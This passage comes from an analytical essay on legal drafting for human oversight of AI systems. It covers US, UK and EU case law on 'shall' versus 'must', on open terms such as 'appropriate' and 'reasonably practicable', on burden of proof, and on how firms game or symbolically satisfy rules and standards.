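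The wilderness duty was "mandatory as to the object to be achieved", but the Bureau had a great deal of discretion over how to achieve it. The statute did not clearly require a ban on vehicles. The group suggested that the court could order the Bureau to comply and let it choose the method. Scalia replied that a judge who made such an order would have to decide whether the Bureau had obeyed it, and would end up involved in the Bureau's daily management. Another of his examples was a duty to manage a park in New Orleans so as to preserve knowledge of the history of jazz.

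The group's second claim was about monitoring. One of the Bureau's plans said that an area open to vehicles "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The Bureau said it had monitored the area informally for years, but the group wanted a continuing programme. The Court held that courts cannot normally compel an agency to do what its land use plan says it "will" do, because a plan sets priorities for work that Congress may not yet have funded. Scalia predicted that enforcing such statements would encourage the Bureau to write much vaguer plans. The plan still had some legal force, since the Bureau could not act inconsistently with it. The Court left open whether a judge could enforce a duty to monitor that came from a regulation.

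The third claim concerned a duty to take a "hard look" at significant new information about environmental effects. The duty applied only while a major federal action was still to occur, and the relevant action, approving the plan, was already complete. A clause that requires human review "before approval of the system" could likewise stop applying on launch day, however much the system changes afterwards.

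Suppose a federal benefits agency is subject to the clause "The agency shall ensure human oversight of the system." It has appointed one official, who never opens a file, and a claimant asks a court to compel proper oversight. Under *Norton*, the claim would probably fail. "Shall" makes the aim mandatory, but oversight is a continuing state of affairs, and the agency could pursue it by reading every case, checking a sample or watching a dashboard. To grant the order, the judge would have to decide whether one official was enough, and then whether whatever the agency tried next was enough.

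A better clause would be "An official must read the claimant's file and record a decision before the agency refuses a claim", because it requires one identifiable act. The Administrative Procedure Act also allows courts to set aside agency actions that are not in accordance with law, so the claimant could challenge the refusal itself instead of asking a judge to make the agency act.

*Norton* interprets a statute about lawsuits against federal agencies. A regulator fining a company for failing to "ensure human oversight", or a customer suing for breach of contract, would not have to satisfy the same test, though somebody would still have to decide how much oversight the clause requires. The test is also a poor measure of whether a duty is worth having. "The agency must appoint an oversight officer by 1 March" passes easily, but an agency can comply without supervising anything.

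### What the drafting guides recommend

Scalia, who wrote both *Castle Rock* and *Norton*, called "shall" "a sloppy mess" in a book he wrote with Garner. Lewenstein (2022) quotes this in an article for Minnesota lawyers and cites plain-language scholar Joseph Kimble's count of more than 1,775 appellate cases interpreting the word. According to the University of Texas' *Should You Use “Shall”?*, the Texas Supreme Court has called "shall" mandatory but has also said that courts often treat it as merely directory, meaning that failure to follow the instruction does not necessarily invalidate what happened.

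Garner points out that "shall" also causes a problem in negative sentences. If "shall" means "has a duty to", then "No person shall deploy the system without human review" means nobody has a duty to deploy it without review, which would leave people free to deploy it that way. Courts understand the intended prohibition, but "No person may" expresses it properly.

The US government now tells its own writers to avoid "shall". *Writing for understanding*, a guide on the government's Digital.gov site, recommends "must" because "shall" can express either an obligation or a prediction. The older Federal Plain Language Guidelines disappeared from their official site in 2025, according to the Center for Plain Language's *U.S. Federal Plain Language Guidelines*, so the Digital.gov text is the current one. In its drafting advice, the Office of the Federal Register rewrites "The Governor shall approve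 it" with "must approve" for an obligation or "will approve" for a future event.

In Britain, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts government bills, also avoids "shall" in new legislation and generally uses "must". The EU's Joint Practical Guide instead uses "shall" for duties in binding acts. The ISO/IEC Directives Part 2, the rules for writing international technical standards, also use "shall" for requirements and reserve "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law. RFC 2119, a 1997 memo that defines these verbs for internet technical standards, gives "must" and "shall" the same meaning.

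| Guide | Must | Shall | Will | Should | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing for understanding* | Obligation | Avoid | – | Recommendation | Discretionary action |
| Office of the Federal Register | Requirement | Replace | Future action | Strong recommendation | Option |
| UK Office of the Parliamentary Counsel | Duty | Avoid in new law | – | – | – |
| EU Joint Practical Guide | – | Duty in a binding act | – | – | – |
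| ISO/IEC Directives Part 2 | Outside constraint | Requirement | – | Recommendation | Permission |
| RFC 2119 | Absolute requirement | Same as "must" | – | Follow unless there is a valid reason not to | Optional |

A dash means that the guide's basic rule on verbs doesn't cover the word.

Because of the conflict over "must", an engineer used to ISO technical standards might read "The operator must review each alert" as a reminder of some law, while an American official would read it as the document's own requirement. The simplest solution is to define the verbs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules of construction*, which apply to part of the US motor carrier rules, define both "shall" and "must" as imperative, "should" as a recommendation and "may" as permission.

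"Will" is the riskiest choice for an oversight duty. The U.S. Forest Service tells staff that the word does not mandate action and not to use it in place of "shall" or "must". That fits the result in *Norton*, where the monitoring promise used "will". Some important policies use it anyway, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 text has "will" where the 2012 version had "shall".

"Should" can be stronger than it looks. Under RFC 2119, someone may depart from a "should" only with a valid reason and after weighing the consequences. An oversight policy could likewise require staff to record their reason each time they skip a recommended review, though they might paste the same sentence every time.

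### The case for keeping "shall"

"Shall" still has defenders, at least in contracts. An article from the State Bar of Michigan explains that Ken Adams, who writes on contract drafting, uses it only to impose duties. "Must" can also express a condition, as in "An applicant must file a form to obtain a review," which doesn't oblige anybody to file a form. If a contract uses "shall" only for duties, a reader can find all of them by searching for the word.

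The Oregon State Bar suggests replacing "shall" with "has a duty to" and checking whether the sentence still makes sense. "The lender shall review each refusal" passes. "The system shall be subject to human oversight" fails because software cannot owe a duty, and the drafter has not said who does. "The United States shall be substituted", the phrase in *Lamagno*, also fails. The test is just as useful for clauses that use "must".

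Consistency is another reason to keep "shall". The UK Government's *Functional Standards writing style guide* still uses it for requirements, and if a drafter adds one "must" to a document full of "shalls", someone could argue that the two words mean different things.

For a new clause, "must" seems better than "shall", because it removes one possible argument about whether the duty is mandatory and has almost no drawbacks. But it would have done little for the plaintiffs in *Norton*, because the Court already accepted that the wilderness duty was mandatory and their difficulty was with the word "manage".

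### The second verb

Both of these clauses contain "must":

- "The system must be designed to allow a person to review each refusal."
- "The lender must review each refusal before sending it."

A requirement that a system "be designed to allow" review is a capability duty, while a requirement to "review" refusals is a conduct duty that arises again with every refusal. Changing "must" to "shall" in either clause would make very little difference, but changing "be designed to allow" to "review" changes who has to act and how often. A staff manual that says employees "should review each refusal" might even produce more reviews than a statute that says systems "must allow review", although nobody could punish an employee who ignored the manual.

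Some verbs only oblige a person to start a process. Colorado officers who could not make an arrest had to "seek a warrant", and the majority in *Castle Rock* regarded this as an entitlement only to procedure. A judge could have refused the warrant, and the police could have chosen when to act on it. An AI clause has the same defect if it says that staff "must refer" doubtful cases or "must notify" the oversight officer but does not require anyone to deal with the referral or notice.

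"Ensure" can be a strong verb if the result is definite. "The insurer must ensure that a doctor reads the file before it denies a claim" gives the insurer no excuse when the doctor doesn't read it. "The insurer must ensure oversight" is weak because "oversight" doesn't specify who must act or what they must do. "Human review", "human involvement" and "human control" have the same problem. A drafter can usually spot the problem by turning the noun into a verb and asking who does it, to what, and when.

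The passive voice leaves a similar gap. "Each refusal must be reviewed" doesn't identify the reviewer, so a lender could argue that a second AI model can be the reviewer.

A contract can combine the two kinds of duty. It could require the vendor of a lending system to build a screen that displays the applicant's file, and require a loan officer to read the file there before the lender sends a refusal. If the contract imposed only the vendor's duty and said the officer "may" use the screen, both companies could comply even if no officer read any applicant's file before the lender sent a refusal.

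## How do courts read "appropriate", "reasonable" and "practicable"?

"The agency must maintain appropriate human oversight" creates a duty but leaves open how much oversight the agency must provide. Courts have read open terms like "appropriate" in very different ways. American courts have often read the word to require little more than a sensible explanation from a federal agency. In a European case about computer security, it required a tax agency to satisfy a judge that its precautions were good enough. The results depended less on the word than on who decided what it required and who had to prove compliance.

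### When an agency decides what is appropriate

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary". In 2012 the EPA confirmed that regulation was appropriate because the emissions endangered health and controls were available, and it considered cost irrelevant to that decision. The EPA separately estimated that regulation would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year, while the quantifiable benefits of cutting the hazardous pollutants would be only $4 million to $6 million. Side benefits, such as lower emissions of fine particles, raised the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion, but the EPA had not based its decision on them.

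In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the EPA had acted unreasonably by ignoring cost when it decided whether to regulate. Justice Scalia's majority opinion treated "appropriate" as a broad term that takes in all the relevant factors. An agency has flexibility in applying the term, but can't ignore an important aspect of the problem, which in this case included cost. The dissenters thought that the EPA could consider cost later, when it decided how strictly to regulate.

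The majority let the EPA decide, within reason, how to account for cost. It did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis or say how much cost would be too much. In 2016 the agency considered cost and again found regulation appropriate. It reversed that finding in 2020, under a different administration, and restored it in 2023.

Suppose a federal benefits agency must maintain "appropriate" human oversight of software that refuses claims, and it decides that one official checking one refusal in a hundred is enough. If the agency never considered how often the software is wrong, a court could find that it had ignored an important aspect of the problem, provided the claimant could meet *Norton*'s requirement of a discrete action. But if the agency wrote a careful analysis of error rates and staffing costs and reached the same conclusion, the decision would probably survive. *Michigan* makes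 it harder to adopt a policy without considering such factors, but it doesn't guarantee that officials will check more refusals.

When the Court decided *Michigan*, federal judges followed *Chevron* deference, which required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion, and his examples of terms that do so included "appropriate" and "reasonable". The judge must then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, predicts that such flexible terms will probably be the most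 reliable way to give agencies discretion after *Loper Bright*.

The discretion in these cases belongs to a government agency, and a private company doesn't get it merely because a statute tells the company to act "appropriately". The same word can work against a company when an agency regulates it. If Congress authorised a regulator to define appropriate oversight for lenders, the regulator could demand a great deal, and a lender that objected would have to argue that the regulator had gone too far.

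### When no court will look

American courts sometimes do not consider whether an agency's reasons were sensible, because the Administrative Procedure Act excludes from judicial review any decision "committed to agency discretion by law".

The U.S. Supreme Court explained what this exclusion means in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. They said untrained staff might administer the drugs and cause a painful death. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued.

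The Court held that judges cannot review a decision if the statute gives them "no meaningful standard" for judging the agency's use of discretion. It also held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, because such a refusal usually involves weighing the agency's resources, priorities and chances of success, which the agency understands better than a court does. The prisoners lost because the drug statute only "authorized" investigations and did not specify when the FDA should seek an injunction.

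Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. The Court contrasted the FDA's statute with the one in *Dunlop v. Bachowski*, a 1975 case about a disputed union election. That statute provided that the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint and, on finding probable cause of a violation, "shall" bring a civil action. The Secretary had investigated and declined to sue. A court could review that decision because the statute listed the circumstances in which he had to act.

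Thus, a demanding oversight duty may have little effect if nobody can make the regulator enforce it. If a federal statute merely authorised a regulator to investigate lenders that fail to supervise their AI systems, an applicant whose complaint the regulator ignored would probably have no case against it. The applicant would have a better chance if the statute required the regulator to investigate every complaint that met stated conditions. The Court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency's general policy amounted to abandoning its responsibilities.

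A single verb can also limit judicial review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that let the director of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever the director "shall deem" it necessary or advisable. The Court held that judges had no standard for reviewing such a dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, although the employee could still bring constitutional claims. The law depended on the director's opinion, not simply on whether the dismissal was in fact necessary or advisable. "The agency must provide such human oversight as it deems appropriate" has the same weakness. Changing "as it deems appropriate" to "as is appropriate" would at least let a claimant argue that the oversight provided was not appropriate.

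### "Reasonably practicable" in British safety law

British workplace safety law has for decades based a strict criminal duty on the phrase "reasonably practicable", even though it sounds lenient. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable".

The usual explanation of "reasonably practicable" comes from an older case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road fell in. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to keep the roof and sides of such roads secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), this duty was absolute unless the owner could prove that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible".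 The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could escape liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that a duty-holder has to adopt a precaution unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the duty-holder could reject any precaution that cost slightly more than it was worth. The guide's examples are deliberately easy. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

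SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that HSE relies on *Edwards* even though the case was a compensation claim, decided 25 years before the 1974 Act, and the Act creates criminal offences. But the British government later told the European Court of Justice that employers prosecuted under the Act have to show gross disproportion, so HSE was not alone in this reading.

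The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974) also requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. Prosecutors do not have to design a better safety system and show that the employer could have afforded it. In 2008, the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Chargot* that prosecutors need only prove that the employer exposed people to a material risk before the burden shifts to the employer.

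Putting the burden of proof on a criminal defendant is unusual, and within months of the Act's passage an MP asked the government to reverse it. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, arguing that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable because their duty required it (Hansard, 1975). In 2002 the Court of Appeal held in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* that the provision was compatible with the presumption of innocence. The arrangement is easier to defend because an employer usually knows far more than an inspector about its machines, staffing and costs.

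The lender in the earlier example called individual review impracticable because it had only two analysts. Safety law doesn't cover refused loans, but under the same test the lender would have to prove that hiring more analysts, or processing fewer applications, would cost grossly more than the harm prevented. It could not rely on having hired only two. It also could not argue that it lacked the money to hire more, since the British government told the European Court that British courts apply the test objectively and ignore an employer's financial position.

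The lender's clause used "where practicable", without "reasonably". British judges have generally treated "practicable" alone as stricter than "reasonably practicable", because it requires what is feasible with current knowledge, with little weight given to cost. A drafter who uses "where practicable" in a contract cannot count on that reading, because a judge may well take the phrase to mean whatever is convenient in the ordinary running of a business.

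### A challenge from Brussels

The European Commission thought the British phrase "reasonably practicable" excused employers too easily. A 1989 EU directive makes employers responsible for workers' safety and health in everything connected with their jobs, with no mention of practicability. Under its preamble, safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. Britain and Ireland had asked for a "reasonably practicable" qualification during the negotiations but failed to get it. The Commission sued Britain, arguing that an employer should remain responsible for any harmful event at work except in unforeseeable or exceptional circumstances.

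The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). The directive did not require employers to be liable without fault. The Commission admitted that the duty did not require a risk-free workplace, and it had not explained clearly enough what the duty did require beyond liability after an accident. The Court therefore could not find that the British qualification reduced the duty.

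HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) announced that the Court had upheld a key element of British law. The UK did win, but the Court found only that the Commission had failed to prove its case. It did not hold that adding "so far as is reasonably practicable" to a duty always leaves the duty intact, so a drafter should not cite the judgment for that. The qualification is demanding in Britain because of *Edwards* and section 40, which another country would not get by borrowing only the phrase.

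### The cost of a second reviewer

Suppose a factory uses an AI system to decide when workers can safely enter an area where robots operate. One employee checks each clearance before anyone goes in. The employer estimates that bad clearances will still kill one worker every 50 years on average. A second reviewer would cost £60,000 a year and prevent half of those deaths.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, values preventing a fatal injury at £2,264,000. This covers both financial costs and an estimate of the human loss. The calculation is then:

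- Deaths prevented each year: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01
- Annual benefit: 0.01 × £2,264,000 = £22,640
- Cost divided by benefit: £60,000 ÷ £22,640 = about 2.65

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the second reviewer, who costs 2.65 times the benefit. To apply gross disproportion, the employer compares that ratio with a "disproportion factor". According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, a precaution is not worth taking if the ratio exceeds the factor. Neither the courts nor HSE has fixed a number, but one HSE directorate has started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For members of the public, it has used 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. Since 2.65 is below 3, this employer should probably hire the second reviewer.

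The answer depends heavily on what share of the deaths the second reviewer would prevent. If it were only a quarter, the benefit would be £11,320 a year and the ratio would be 5.3, so the employer could probably refuse. The ratio falls to 3 if the reviewer prevents about 44 per cent of the deaths. An employer who wants to avoid the expense therefore has a reason to assume that the reviewer would prevent few of them.

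The burden of proof helps here because the employer has to support its assumption, and a seeded-error test would be much better evidence than a manager's guess. But the employer could get a low score by running the test badly, since a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved the clearance may simply agree. HSE expects duty-holders to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, which would at least show how much the answer depends on the 44 per cent figure.

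The example leaves out non-fatal injuries, and counting them would increase the benefit. HSE does not accept a calculation like this on its own. Its inspectors normally start with recognised good practice and expect the duty-holder to follow it or do something equally effective. They turn to first principles when a technology is too new to have recognised good practice, as many forms of AI oversight probably still are.

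The method could also work outside safety law. A contract could require a second reviewer for loan refusals "unless the lender proves that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the errors prevented". The parties would find it difficult to agree on how much a wrongful refusal harms the applicant, but they would at least be arguing about errors rather than the lender's convenience.

### Proving that security was "appropriate"

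According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Cybercrime* (2023), the media reported in July 2019 that someone had broken into the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data about millions of people. Many of them sued. The GDPR requires a data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to take "appropriate" technical and organisational security measures. A Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice how to judge whether the agency had done so.

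The agency won on one point, that the successful attack did not in itself prove its security inappropriate. As European Law Blog (2024) explains, the opposite rule would have denied controllers the chance to present evidence in their defence. The GDPR also lets a controller avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

The agency lost on the burden of proof, as the Court held that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) notes that national courts must assess in substance whether the measures were appropriate. According to ICLR's case report, a judge must analyse the nature and content of the measures, how the controller applied them, and their practical effects on security. Having a security policy is relevant to the content of the measures but provides little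 evidence of their effects.

Under the judgment, a controller also cannot assume that an expert's report will always be enough, and a court need not always obtain one. This matters for AI oversight because a company may be tempted to commission an audit and treat the certificate as conclusive.

A judge who examined the lender's two-page memo in this way would need more than the memo. The judge would want to know what the analysts had on their screens, how long they spent on refusals, and how many mistakes they caught. The lender would still have some choice, since the GDPR requires controllers to take account of cost, risk and the state of the art. It might well persuade the judge that small overdrafts need less attention than mortgages. But it would need evidence of its actual practice, and having collected none would hurt its case.

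The ruling concerned data security, so it doesn't settle how courts will read "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. ICLR's summary traces the burden of proof to three provisions of the GDPR, not to the word "appropriate". One of them, Article 5(2), makes the controller responsible for complying with the law's basic principles and for being able to demonstrate that compliance. A drafter who wants the same result should include a similar provision rather than rely on the word "appropriate".

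The Bulgarian claimants also had a realistic way to reach a court, because the same judgment held that fear of one's data being misused can in itself be compensable damage. Otherwise, many people would have had to wait for a thief to use their data before they could ask a court whether the agency had protected it.

### When an open term is too vague to punish

In the United States, a legislature that attaches penalties to an open term risks having a court declare the whole provision void for vagueness. The Constitution's due process clauses allow this if ordinary people cannot tell what the provision prohibits, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily.

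"Unreasonable" has failed this test. During the First World War, Congress made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck the provision down because a shopkeeper could not know which price a jury would later consider unreasonable. Yet eight years earlier, in *Nash v. United States*, the Court had upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes pointed out that the law often makes a person's fate depend on correctly estimating a matter of degree.

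In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law as too vague. The provision covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", and it failed mainly because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate its risk, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The majority said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. The Court also tolerates more vagueness in laws that carry civil rather than criminal penalties, and in laws that regulate business, partly because companies can take advice or ask a regulator. A law is more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if it requires that the defendant acted knowingly or willfully.

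A statute that made it a crime to "deploy an AI system without appropriate human oversight" would be vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. A developer could plausibly argue that nobody knew whether the law required a person to approve every output or just to watch a dashboard. The statute would be much safer if it punished only willful violations, listed the factors that make oversight appropriate, or let a regulator define the term in advance. California's SB 1120 is safer in this respect because it lists what the clinician must consider and makes only willful violations a crime.

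Companies have begun to challenge AI laws as too vague. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. xAI argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague, and also made free speech and trade secret claims. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The suit is only indirect evidence of how an oversight clause would fare, because AB 2013 concerns disclosure, but "high-level" is the same kind of term as "appropriate".

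The doctrine does not apply to every open term. *Michigan* concerned an instruction to an agency, and the EPA's misreading of "appropriate" did not by itself expose anyone to punishment. A contract between a hospital and a software vendor can also use the word without raising this constitutional problem, though it may cause the parties problems later.

### What makes an open term demanding

The same requirement of "appropriate human oversight" can lead to different outcomes depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a refused applicant sues the lender for failing to provide it, and nobody has ever measured how many wrongful refusals the analysts miss. If the applicant has to prove that the oversight was inadequate, the lender will probably win, helped by its own failure to keep track. The lender will probably lose if it has to prove that the oversight was adequate, because it has no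 measurements to show.

That is the main reason the British and Bulgarian cases were harder on duty-holders than the American ones. There, the employer and the tax agency had the information and had to produce it, and a court then judged it independently. In *Michigan*, the EPA had to give reasons but kept the power to decide what was appropriate. In *Webster*, the director of the CIA did not even have to satisfy a court that the dismissal was advisable.

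A drafter can therefore keep "appropriate" and still write a fairly strict clause, such as "The lender must provide appropriate human oversight and, in any dispute, must prove that it did so by evidence of how reviewers performed." The word "appropriate" lets the oversight vary with the kind of loan. The reference to performance matters because a lender that only had to prove "compliance" would offer its policy and training records.

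Shifting the burden of proof to the lender also has drawbacks. A small credit union may supervise well but be unable to afford the tests that would prove it. Larger firms may respond by producing more records, many of them unnecessary. The lender doesn't have to prove anything until somebody brings a case, so applicants need a right to sue or a regulator that has to act on complaints.

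## When does an exact rule constrain better than an open standard?

A lender that must provide "appropriate" human oversight cannot be certain what that requires until a judge decides a case. The drafter could settle the question in advance by writing "A loan officer must read the applicant's file before the lender sends a refusal." Legal theorists call this a rule because, like a speed limit, it sets the requirement before anyone acts. "Appropriate human oversight" is a standard, like a duty to drive carefully, because a court decides afterward what it required.

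An exact rule often constrains more tightly than an open standard. But it also shows a duty-holder exactly what to avoid, and inspectors do not always apply exact rules more consistently than vague standards.

### What each form costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules take more effort to write, because the legislator has to study the problem and choose an answer in advance. Standards take more effort to apply, because each person who has to comply, and each court, must work out the answer again. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often people will apply the law.

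Suppose an exact rule on reviewing loan refusals would cost £500,000 to research and write, and £100 each time a lender, regulator or court applied it. A duty of "appropriate oversight" would cost £50,000 to write but £1,000 per use, mostly for lawyers' advice on what it means. The rule would cost £450,000 more at the start and save £900 per use, so the two would break even at 500 uses.

| Number of uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
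|---|---|---|
| 50 | £505,000 | £100,000 |
| 500 | £550,000 | £550,000 |
| 3,000 | £800,000 | £3,050,000 |

On these invented figures, a duty that thousands of lenders have to interpret is better written as a rule. A regulator that expects to approve two or three AI systems for controlling power stations could reasonably rely on a standard and examine each system closely.

Kaplow also argued that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule than a standard, because they can look up the rule before they act. A small credit union might read a one-line rule, but guess what "appropriate" means rather than pay £1,000 to find out. The rule's advantage shrinks if courts fill in the standard over time. Once a binding judgment establishes that checking one refusal in a hundred is not enough, other lenders can look that up too, although someone has to pay for the first lawsuit.

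### Mistakes and changing technology

Rules also produce wrong results, because their writers can't foresee every case. A rule can be overinclusive, covering cases it should leave alone, or underinclusive, missing cases it should cover. A requirement to spend five minutes on every loan refusal would waste time on an accidental duplicate application, and it would do nothing for a person the system approved for a loan they could not repay.

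*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compares nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States and gives a real example of overinclusion. An inspector in Chicago found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the regulations forbade. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either would have been upsetting. The inspector ignored the breach but warned the managers that a colleague might cite them for it.

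Errors can change the cost comparison. Suppose that the rule gives a wrong result in 10 per cent of uses and the standard in 4 per cent, and that each wrong result costs £5,000. Including these losses, each use of the rule costs £600 and each use of the standard costs £1,200, so the break-even point rises from 500 uses to 750. If the rule went wrong in 22 per cent of uses, both would cost £1,200 per use and the rule would never recover its higher drafting cost. A drafter will rarely know these percentages. A judge who doesn't understand the technology might also make more errors applying a standard than a well-researched rule would produce.

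Adding detail can sometimes fix an overinclusive rule. Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how complex it is, so a rule can be complex too. It could, for example, set different review times for twenty kinds of loan. Such a rule would fit individual cases better, but it would take more work to write and would give lenders a reason to reclassify their loans.

Fast-changing technology strengthens the case for standards because a rule may become obsolete before it has paid for itself. Suppose people apply the law 200 times a year. Over five years, or 1,000 uses, the rule would cost £600,000 and the standard £1,050,000, ignoring errors. If the rule became obsolete after two years, it would have cost £540,000 and the standard £450,000, and the legislator would have to pay for a new rule.

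Exact rules for AI oversight can become outdated as the technology changes. A rule on how long a reviewer must look at each output suits a system that produces separate outputs. It would fit badly if the system worked as an agent and took hundreds of steps before anyone saw a result. But some exact rules would last much longer. "An official must read the claimant's file before the agency refuses a claim" does not mention the technology, so it makes as much sense for a new model as for an old one.

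The cost comparison works best for duty-holders who want to know what the law requires so they can comply. A lender that would rather not pay for supervision may spend the same money finding a way around the law.

### How companies get around exact rules

The sociologist Doreen McBarnet spent years interviewing lawyers, accountants, regulators and business people about tax and company accounts. Her paper *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001) describes "creative compliance", or following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Unlike a company that hides income or invents expenses, a company that does this can argue that it acted legally. Even if a court disagrees, the company usually avoids the penalties and stigma of fraud because it had a legal argument for what it did.

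One of McBarnet's examples is the "orphan subsidiary", which British companies used in the 1980s to keep debts and losses out of their accounts. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries in the group accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of its board. But A could take half of the shares and have its bank take the other half. A and the bank would each appoint half of the directors, but A's directors would have twice as many votes as the bank's. A would then control B without meeting either part of the definition.

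Legislators can close such a gap, but companies may find another. Some British financial firms paid large bonuses in shares because national insurance contributions, a payroll charge, did not apply to shares. The government extended the charge to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms then began paying in fine wine, which employees could also sell immediately but which was not traded on such an exchange.

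An exact oversight rule can be gamed in the same way. Suppose a loan officer must keep each applicant's file open for at least 60 seconds before approving a refusal. The officer could open fifty files at once, wait a minute, and approve all fifty refusals. The log would truthfully record more than 60 seconds for every file. If the rule applied only to loans of £5,000 or more, the lender could offer most of its customers £4,999. Definitions are just as vulnerable. New York City's hiring law, for example, covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion.

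McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, found the same approach in banking before the 2008 crisis. One banking lawyer said traders would ask clients what product they needed, look at the pricing models, and then ask "what legal hurdles are there?" McBarnet argues that however regulators had worded the rules, the banks would have looked for a competitive advantage in getting round them.

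The wording can still matter, even if that is true of the banks' attitude. In 1989 Parliament replaced the old definition of a subsidiary with a broader one based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded with joint ventures split equally between two owners, each of which could claim not to control the business. This was still avoidance, but it required another company willing to own half, whereas an orphan subsidiary needed only a cooperative bank. Creative compliance also takes money and expertise, so a rule that a large bank can avoid may still bind a small lender.

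### How vague standards turn into paperwork

Open standards are harder to avoid by rearranging a transaction, because a judge can look at what the arrangement really does. But if a law doesn't specify what counts as compliance, the organisations it governs can define compliance themselves, and judges may come to accept their definition.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied this process in American employment discrimination law in *When organizations rule* (2011). Employers set up grievance procedures, evaluation procedures and anti-harassment policies. These became symbols of compliance within organisations, and then influenced what judges counted as compliance. The researchers call this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law takes part of its content from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. Adopting such structures without changing what happens at work is often called symbolic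 compliance.

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman analysed a representative sample of judicial opinions in federal discrimination cases from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the presence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked.

This result supports the theory, though less strongly than a separate test would, because the two articles use the same data set. It also doesn't prove that the policies swayed the judges. A judge who had already decided for the employer might mention its anti-harassment policy only to make the opinion more convincing. And some of those employers may really have treated their workers fairly.

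The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a statute requires lenders to provide "meaningful human oversight". One large lender sets up an AI oversight committee, trains its staff once a year and opens a mailbox for complaints. Consultants recommend the arrangement to other lenders, and within a few years nearly all of them have it. When a refused applicant sues one of them, the lender shows the judge that it does everything other responsible lenders do. The judge finds the oversight meaningful without asking whether anyone read the applicant's file. None of the lenders looked for a loophole, and many of their managers may believe that the law requires a committee.

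In the Bulgarian data breach case, the European Court of Justice told national courts to examine the practical effects of security measures. A judge taking that approach would ask how many wrongful refusals the committee had ever found. Much American law instead rewards companies for having an internal compliance programme. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* points out that environmental, securities, health care and several other areas of law reduce or remove a company's liability if it can show that its programme is "effective". Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes deter misconduct.

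Some of these structures may do some good. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book on the subject, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective and leaves it to future research. An AI oversight committee would be more than symbolic if it could suspend the lending system and had once done so.

### Evidence from accounting

Accounting provides some of the best evidence on how people respond to exact and open wording. Accountants call all their official reporting requirements "standards", even very precise ones, so a precise accounting standard is a rule in the sense used here.

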